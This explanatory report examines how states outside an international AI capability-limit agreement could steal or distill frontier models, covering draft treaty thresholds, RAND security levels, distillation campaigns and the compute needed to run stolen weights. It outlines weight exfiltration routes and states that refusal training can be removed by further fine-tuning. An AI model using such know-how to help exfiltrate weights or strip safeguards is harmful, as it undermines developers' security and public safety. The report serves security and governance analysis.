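# Theft of frontier AI models by states outside an international agreement on capability limits

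## AI capability limits, stolen model weights and states outside an agreement

An AI capability limit is an agreed ceiling on how powerful AI systems may become. Researchers, legislators and, more recently, some leading AI companies have proposed such limits, mostly because they fear that developers will build systems nobody can control. An international agreement could give a limit legal force, but only in the states that join it. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, and anyone who gets into a server that stores them can copy them.

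Suppose the United States, China and most other countries agree not to develop AI beyond a certain capability level, and they keep their word. One country stays out of the agreement. Its intelligence service gets into a data center in a member state, copies the best model there and gives it to engineers at home, who continue training it. Because the members have stopped advancing their own models, that country soon takes the lead and extends it with each improvement. Its engineers did not have to repeat the years of work that produced the model, and might never have managed it themselves.

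The spies took the model's weights, which are the learned numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or change it. Training adjusts those numbers, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers usually start with pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. Post-training then turns the result into something that can write code or work through a science problem. A thief gets the results of both stages and can add more post-training.

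A capability limit can apply to a model's abilities, as measured in tests, or to training compute as a proxy for them. Members are states that the agreement binds, and outsiders are states that never signed it or have withdrawn. The limit may fail its purpose if even one capable state stays outside the agreement. This is the universality problem, and theft makes it worse by increasing the number of capable states.

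No such agreement is in force as of December 2026. There are drafts, though, and one of them is detailed enough to reason about.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI, built with anything like present methods, would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its technical governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a treaty article by article, with commentary. They define artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond people in cognitive ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. To keep members well short of it, they set limits on training compute:

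| Training run | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned |
| Any permitted run above 10^22 FLOP | Report in advance; US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |

The compute thresholds are guesses, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, whereas training operations can be counted. The 10^24 FLOP threshold is slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025 (the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3×10^24 FLOP for its V3 model). It is also below the level at which Scher and colleagues expected training with the algorithms of that time to become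 dangerous.

The frontier has moved since. According to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. McCandlish was correcting people who assume much larger figures. Even so, a model that took just under 10^26 FLOP would be at almost a hundred times the proposed ceiling.

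A cap on compute alone would not stop AI capabilities from improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve, so they would also ban research into better training methods. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also expects AI to keep improving under a compute cap alone. A state outside the agreement would not be bound by a research ban and could keep improving its algorithms, though presumably more slowly once the members' laboratories had stopped contributing.

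The 10^23 FLOP limit matters most for theft. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using these models, but think one could stop large modifications. Members may also keep running their existing AI services on supervised chips. When such an agreement took effect, the best models in the world would therefore still be on members' servers. Most would have been trained well past the new ceiling, and only the ban on further training would stop members from developing them further. A state outside the agreement that stole a copy could ignore that ban.

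The draft's verification system depends on monitoring chips. Members would have to house every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

In the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which acts by consensus. Each can veto decisions of the technical body that sets definitions and adjusts thresholds. Other states can join the coalition but don't get a seat, because Scher and colleagues want few governments to have to agree before anything can change. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same thresholds but has a 15-seat council that decides most matters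 by majority. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. This would give Russia, Britain and France a reason to join that the two-power council does not. Both drafts also restrict chip exports to states outside the agreement and provide for action against states that build superintelligence anyway, and the two-power draft includes terms for withdrawal.

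### Limits proposed in late 2026

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. A year later, there is still no public record of any government supporting it, but the idea of limiting AI capabilities has spread.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar in Congress, would outlaw any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill's summary defines the limit by ability and gives no FLOP figure. Development of advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place, and individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. American foreign policy would aim to prevent superintelligence everywhere through international agreements, work with allies and export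 controls. When the sponsors presented the bill on September 23, the Associated Press reporter Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The companies' proposals are looser. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for comparing models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his argument in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, built on Pachocki's argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would loosen as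 safety methods improved, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures for pretraining loss, which is the same measure in another form, and welcomed work on shared standards. Kaplan has doubts about using loss as the basis for a limit because it reflects only the raw model after pretraining. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at science and programming. An outsider could steal a raw model that complied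 with such a limit and make it much more capable through months of reinforcement learning without changing its pretraining score.

None of these proposals would bind a state outside the agreement. Altman, Brockman and Kaplan are writing to fellow developers, and the bill could influence foreign governments only through diplomacy and trade.

### Goals that need every state, and goals that do not

How much one state outside the agreement matters depends on the purpose of the limit. Finke lists dangers that the signatories might have in mind: AI systems acting on their own, up to and including human extinction; military AI that upsets mutual deterrence; catastrophic misuse, such as engineered pandemics; and economic trouble, such as rising unemployment. A treaty against economic trouble can be worth having even if a good deal of AI development escapes it. If forty states slow down to give their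 workers time to adjust and one small state does not, the forty lose some business to it but keep most of the benefit they wanted. The same is true of an agreement meant mainly to ease a commercial race.

The risk of extinction is different. If a single uncontrolled AI system could kill everyone, a ban by 190 governments would not protect their people from one built in another country.

Scher and colleagues contrast their proposal with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty has 191 parties, and historians and diplomats generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea acquired them after leaving. Scher and colleagues think the world could not live with even one such failure in the case of superintelligence, as it has with these four. They therefore ask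 members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent its development in states that have not joined. The nuclear treaty only obliges nuclear states not to transfer their weapons or help others build any.

The other two dangers fall somewhere in between. For deterrence, the danger depends almost entirely on which state is outside the agreement. Members could probably tolerate a small, poor state leading in military AI, but they could not tolerate a rival of their own size doing so. The danger of engineered pandemics depends more on how many people can access a dangerous model than on how many governments can, so one careless outsider that shared its stolen copy widely could do most of the damage.

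Even under the strictest goal, a state could break the rule without causing the catastrophe, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low to leave a buffer. An outsider that trained a new model with 3×10^24 FLOP and 2025 algorithms would break the members' rule, but the model would be roughly like DeepSeek-V3. Theft shrinks the buffer because the thief starts from the best model the members had when they stopped. How much of the buffer remains depends on how far that model was from the dangerous level. Nobody knows that distance, which Scher and colleagues give as a reason to stop early.

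The case for covering every state assumes that superintelligence would escape its makers' control. People who reject that assumption will still worry about states outside the agreement, but their concern will be who ends up with the power.

### Three kinds of outsider

States outside the agreement differ most in the chips they have. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, under efficiency assumptions they describe as realistic but optimistic. The times below are based on scaling up that rate.

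A small state with few chips might own 1,000 H100-equivalents. Training a 10^26 FLOP model on them would take more than three years, which more or less rules out the attempt. If the state stole the weights of such a model, it could skip that training and add 10^23 FLOP of post-training, the limit for members of the agreement, in little more than a day. Its cluster might also escape detection. Scher and colleagues expect that a site with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, but say it is unclear whether one with 1,000 could be found.

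A middle power might have 10,000 chips and could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months. If it has the engineers and the data, it can build capable models on its own, so theft saves it time and helps it avoid mistakes. Its chip supply is vulnerable because it buys chips abroad, largely from companies that members of the agreement could control, and has to keep replacing them as they age. Such a state is close to the outsider in Finke's analysis, which has much less capability than the signatories, but not a negligible amount, and at some point acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit.

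The rival great power makes its own chips, so members of the agreement cannot cut off its supply, and the time pressure is worst in its case. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a leading country that halts while a follower six months behind continues. The follower catches up in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and do not measure any real country. They also assume that knowledge spreads from the leader gradually, and in smaller amounts as the gap closes. Stolen weights would arrive all at once and might close most of the gap on the first day.

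Scher and colleagues exclude this third outsider by assuming that the United States and China are founders. They include both because they estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, whereas if both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years. Finke similarly puts the NATO states and China inside the agreement. That leaves the small state and the middle power as possible outsiders. Scher and colleagues believe that a coalition led by the two strongest AI powers could bring in nearly all such states or hold back the rest. This seems reasonable for the middle power, which depends on imported chips, but less so for the small state, which needs so few.

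Taiwan fits none of the three categories. Its factories produce most of the world's AI chips, but its contested status complicates signing any international agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The rival great power could also withdraw from the agreement it helped found, and it would then be an outsider with its laboratories and chip factories intact. Scher and colleagues worry about a lesser version of this, in which a state joins, builds up a chip industry while it is a member in good standing, and then leaves. They would therefore require both Washington and Beijing to consent to sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members.

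## How outside states obtain frontier capabilities, and how well they are guarded

The spies in the opening example copied a model's weights. As of December 2026, no state has been publicly confirmed to have done this to a leading AI developer. Outsiders can also obtain frontier capabilities in other ways. They can steal the methods and code developers use to train models. They can send a member's model millions of questions and train their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Chinese companies already do this on a large scale. Outsiders can also legally download models whose developers have published the weights.

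| Route | What the taker gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The whole model, free of the developer's monitoring | Chips to run it; the data and know-how to build a successor |
| Stealing methods and code | A better way to train its own models | A trained model; the data and chips to make one |
| Distillation | Some of the stronger model's skills, in its own model | The rest of those skills; independence from the stronger model |
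| Downloading open weights | A whole model, lawfully | The best models, which their developers keep closed |

### Copying the weights

Most people in the field use a security scale from RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US national security establishment. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on weights because they hold the result of everything else a developer pays for. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids those costs and needs only chips and the architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

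The defender's main advantage is that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can slow their theft by capping how much data leaves its servers. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take 23 days to get out, and someone might notice in that time. Anthropic uses such caps and requires two people to approve any access to the weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document. RAND says that most work with a model does not require reading its weights in full, so a company can give its staff tools that run the model but cannot copy it. However, in *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that some developers still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops.

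RAND cited news reports that a Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, but it regarded only one as a clear case of a leading model leaking irretrievably, and it attributed neither leak to a state. In April 2026 a few contractors at data-labeling firms obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights. The contractors could send the model questions, which is the access distillation requires, but they could not copy the model itself.

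The lack of a confirmed state theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a state that had copied a model would keep quiet about it and the victim might never find out. Chinese companies have put a great deal of effort into distilling American models since at least late 2024, which would be odd if they already had the weights. This is some indirect evidence that no theft has happened, but a Chinese intelligence service could have the weights and not share them.

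### Stealing methods and code

Training know-how is harder to guard than weights. A follow-up RAND study found that algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A company can lock its weights in a few data centers, but an architecture is small enough for one engineer to remember, and many more people need to know it than need access to the weights. Engineers also lawfully take know-how with them when they change jobs, so outsiders can get some of it by hiring them.

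Stolen training methods take longer to use than stolen weights, because the thief still needs data and chips to train a model, but they stay useful for longer. By the earlier estimate, algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. An outsider whose methods are two years behind the members' would therefore need a ninth of the compute if it stole the whole difference. The small state with 1,000 H100-equivalents would then need about four months, instead of more than three years, to match what it could previously have built with 10^26 FLOP. This is the most the theft could save, since stolen documents rarely contain everything and the thief's engineers have to make the methods work without the people who invented them. Even so, a state that could hardly attempt such a run before could now consider it, and could train more models afterward.

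### Distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation widespread and legitimate, and notes that laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. The review describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's existing Qwen2.5-72B model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of chips because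 they can reuse one expensive query many times.

The commercial campaigns are far bigger. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In a June 10 letter to two US senators, Anthropic described a campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the campaign ran from April 22 to June 5 and produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges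 per day, no more than a busy customer might send, which helps to explain how the campaign could last six weeks.

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Much of the traffic goes through resellers that disguise where requests come from. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes about half a dozen such resellers in one Beijing office building.

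The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it has made their development much faster and cheaper. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 and V3 first appeared. The agencies may mean later updates of the DeepSeek models. This possible error does not undermine the main accusation, which matches what Anthropic says it saw on its own systems, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which models were used to train which others.

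The extent of the Chinese state's involvement matters for an agreement between states. The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness," which is a weaker claim than that the government directed them. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but do not tell companies to distill American models. Some state bodies do use American models this way, however. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained defense systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

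US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese officials at meetings in Chengdu in July. A US official familiar with the exchange told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but it made no concrete commitments.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. The US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was one factor among several, and pointed to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. These positions are compatible, since a main reason can also be one of several. Neither side has offered numbers, and each has a motive: US officials want support for tighter controls,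 and people close to the developers want credit for their own work.

In its August report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and its model gets measurably better at coding, cyberattacks or biology. The 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba are nearly three thousand times that number, although many of them may have been useless for training. Anthropic's own tests give the best clue that distillation improves the attacker's model. The company's researchers trained base models on Claude transcripts, with and without defenses that hide part of the model's reasoning. The defenses clearly reduced the gains in coding and cyberattack skills, so the gains without them must have been substantial. Results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get around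 them, and at the time they covered only its Fable 5 model.

Reuters notes, however, that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Once the members of an agreement stopped improving their models, a state outside it could keep learning from those models until it had roughly caught up, but would then have to make any further advances itself.

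Members could also prevent distillation by cutting off access to their models, but paying customers would lose access too. On June 12, two days after Anthropic's letter, the Commerce Department restricted the company's latest Mythos and Fable models over fears that foreign military intelligence would use them, and Anthropic disabled access to them worldwide.

### Downloading open weights

An outside state that downloads a published model gets everything it would get by stealing the weights, without the risk. A published model cannot be recalled, and RAND's researchers point out that guarding particular copies of it no longer has any value.

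The drawback of open models is that the best of them trail the best closed ones, by less than a year, though the gap depends on the measure. A blogger who summarized Anthropic's August report considers the open Chinese model GLM-5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only by invitation because of its skill at cyberattacks. If that is even roughly right, an outside state that wants a model for cyberattacks has little need to steal one.

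Open models also make distillation more useful. A state with few chips can skip pretraining by downloading an open model, as the Shanghai researchers could with Qwen, and training it further on a closed model's answers. Members of an agreement would presumably stop publishing new frontier models, but they could do nothing about the copies already in circulation.

### The RAND security levels

Of the four routes, only copying gives an outsider the best closed model in full. RAND's researchers set out in 2024 to describe what it would take to prevent that. They interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 distinct ways of getting at a model's weights. The experts then estimated whether each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, could carry out each one. From this RAND derived five security levels, each matched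 to a class of attacker:

| Security level | Attacker it should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The same states' top-priority operations |

The scores behind the scale are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. No one has published a test of a laboratory's defenses against a major intelligence service. A rating is therefore a judgment about what a set of defenses should withstand.

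The step from level 4 to level 5 matters most because an outsider that saw a chance to overtake the great powers would probably make the theft a top priority. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which turns RAND's highest level into concrete requirements, defines level 5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The first version has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to plan. Its target date is 2028 or 2029.

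RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) outlines a design for a purpose-built facility that runs finished models. The design divides the computer system into strictly separate parts, uses links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction, and relies on mathematically verified protocols where information has to cross between parts. Existing laboratories would be hard to convert, because hundreds of researchers need to work with the models every day and customers expect to reach them online. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach that level.

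### The level laboratories had reached by late 2026

On December 4 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3 and well short of the security needed to stop a state like China. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

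Anthropic's own statements support this, and they carry more weight because the company knows its systems and has no interest in appearing vulnerable to theft. Anthropic introduced its current security standard in May 2025 and described it as protection against non-state threats. That same month it amended its policy to exclude from its scope all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Previously, the policy had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders recruited by states. Anthropic's August 2026 report again put states with novel attack methods out of scope and added that no frontier developer meets the bar of protecting against them. Anthropic has little inside knowledge of its rivals' defenses, but none of them has publicly shown otherwise. Its 2026 policy names level 4 as the aim for the industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief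 executive, as Mowshowitz notes with approval in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Money is part of the problem. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more on security and should be required to. Rosen says the measures that would help most are cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could also slow the development of new models, which gives companies in a race a reason to put them off.

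The number of capable attackers is growing. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. RAND sorted attackers largely by resources and skill. If models supply much of the skill, a small state may be able to attempt attacks that only a large one could in 2024. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do, but Anthropic expects attackers to improve faster than defenses.

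### How an agreement changes the incentives for theft

At present a stolen model loses its value quickly, because within a year its developer has a better one and anyone can download one about as good. Under an agreement, members' best models would stop improving and nobody inside the agreement would publish a better one, so a copy stolen in the fifth year might be worth nearly as much as one stolen in the first. A slow operation, such as placing an agent in a laboratory and waiting for them to be promoted, would then be much more worthwhile than it is now.

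Defenders would have to protect a model for correspondingly longer, so security that is tolerable in a race may be inadequate under a freeze. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider has a one in ten chance each year of copying a model. The risk of theft is then 10 percent if the model matters for one year, 41 percent if it matters for five years, and 65 percent if it matters for ten.

Restricting the other routes to frontier capabilities would increase the incentive to steal model weights. Anthropic wrote in its August report that stricter checks on its customers and better defenses against distillation make it harder to use a model without safeguards, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Members of the agreement would have the same effect on a larger scale if they stopped publishing models and cut off suspicious customers.

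Verification could create new opportunities for theft. Once members had declared their large clusters, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft requires, outsiders would know where to look for models. On-site inspections would also bring more people into the facilities. Some would work for a rival government, and an outsider could try to recruit any of them. A state could also join the agreement, learn the layout of other members' facilities through inspections, and then leave.

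How much inspections add to the risk of theft depends on what inspectors can access. They need to know how many chips there are and what kind of computation is running on them, and neither requires a copy of the weights. If the monitoring equipment cannot read a model, a corrupt inspector could leak a site's floor plan but not the model. Anthropic lists the spread of its computing across many providers, some with weaker security, as one reason its weights are getting harder to protect. A rule that put all large clusters in a limited number of monitored sites could reverse that spread and make weights easier to protect, provided the sites were well guarded.

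A freeze would also remove the main excuse for weak security, which is that isolating models slows the development of new ones. Members would have agreed to stop that development, so far fewer researchers would need daily access. Companies could then move finished models into facilities like the one RAND has designed and keep selling their use from there. But these facilities would take years to build, and the models would be worth stealing as soon as the freeze began.

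The members would also have to agree on a minimum security standard. If several of them hold models of similar strength, a thief needs to steal only the worst-guarded one, and the company that saved money on its security would bear only a small part of the damage.

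## What a state can do with a stolen model

A state that has stolen a model can run it, adapt it, use it to produce training data and do AI research, and eventually train a successor. Running and adapting the model take few chips and no rare skill. Research and new training take far more chips and skill, but they could allow the state to surpass an agreement's members in AI capability.

Suppose the stolen model has 2 trillion parameters (weights) but uses only 100 billion of them for each token it processes, a design common among large models. This size is realistic, since Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. As in the earlier calculations, each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations per second.

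### Running the model

At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model fill 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can barely hold the weights. The chips must also store the text the model is working on, so 32 is a more realistic minimum. At 2025 prices, 32 H100s cost about $1 million. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

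The Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored. Together these have 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is too little for this model at one byte per parameter. Engineers can make the model fit by compressing the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality. Barnett, who works at the same institute, thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

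Many engineers already run large open models with free software, so even a small state could probably find enough of them to run a stolen one. They might need a few weeks to adapt the software to an unfamiliar architecture. Once the model is running, the agreement's members have no reliable way to undo the theft. The thief could promise to delete the files, but Barnett calls verifying the deletion an unsolved problem.

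The number of AI workers a state can run depends on its chips. Producing one token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, or 2×10^11 in this example, so an H100 could in theory produce 5,000 tokens per second. In practice, chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so the table uses 500 tokens per second. One worker is a copy of the model that produces 50 tokens per second around the clock, much faster than anyone can type. The last two columns show how long the same chips would need for training.

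| Outsider (illustrative) | H100-equivalents | AI workers | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cluster | 16 | 160, with compressed weights | 2 years | 200 years |
| Small state | 1,000 | 10,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| Middle power | 10,000 | 100,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| Rival great power | 1 million | 10 million | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

These are rough numbers. If the model used all its parameters for every token, each state could run only a twentieth as many workers, and long tasks would reduce the number further because they take more memory. No state could devote a million chips to a single training run, so the great power's training times are only lower bounds.

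An AI worker is also not equal to a human employee. The research organization Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in November 2026 and reports in *Our latest work* that none met its standard for an employee. Ten thousand copies of a stolen model could still do a great deal of programming, translation, surveillance or hacking for a government that has few specialists.

The number of AI agents each chip can run is also rising. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Counting a state's chips in H100-equivalents, which measure raw computing power, will therefore increasingly understate how many agents it can run.

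### Adapting the model

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who holds the weights can remove this training fairly easily, according to Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The thief trains the model a little further on examples in which it complies. Further training can also teach the model a local language or an army's procedures.

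Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token, 2 to run the model and 4 to work out how to adjust it. Further training on 4 billion tokens would therefore take 2.4×10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in less than two days. Even a member could do this much under the draft without telling anyone.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Ordinary training stores several extra numbers for each parameter, up to about 16 bytes in all, so adjusting the whole model would take 32 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 400 H100s. The small state has that many. A hidden cluster could leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, which is usually enough to change a model's behavior.

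Making the model more capable is harder. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This requires many tasks with answers that a computer can check, and specialists who can keep the training stable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that companies with few chips will probably have to build these tasks and do this training themselves, even if they can copy a stronger model's answers. For a state with no AI industry, assembling the team could take longer than the computation. The small state could do 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, ten times what the draft allows members to add to an existing model, in 12 days.

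### Generating training data

A state with the weights can distill the model without customer accounts and run as many queries as its chips allow. It can also read the model's full reasoning and the probability the model assigns to every possible next token. Another model can learn more from these than from finished answers.

Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have drawn 100 billion tokens from Claude. The 32 H100s in the example would produce 4 billion tokens in three days and 100 billion in about ten weeks. The small state's 1,000 chips would produce 100 billion in just over two days.

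The state could use these tokens to train smaller models that take less computing power to run. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from R1. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.1 percent and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.1 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for R1 itself. At one byte per parameter, the larger of the two would fit on a single H100, so the state could use it in places that have no data center.

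Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of capability across a broad range of tasks with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It doubts that a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities. Distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, and a state that has stolen the best model has already caught up.

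### Speeding up AI research

A state might benefit most from a stolen model by using it to improve AI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had staff inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

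Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4-fold. In July, METR (2026) had also collected researchers' estimates of how much AI increased their own productivity, which ranged from about twofold to fourfold. METR advised great caution in interpreting them.

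Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If AI systems doing research caused the speedup, a state that stole the model could hope for something similar. But gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. In that case, the speedup came from accumulated know-how and spare chips, and stealing the finished model would not reproduce it.

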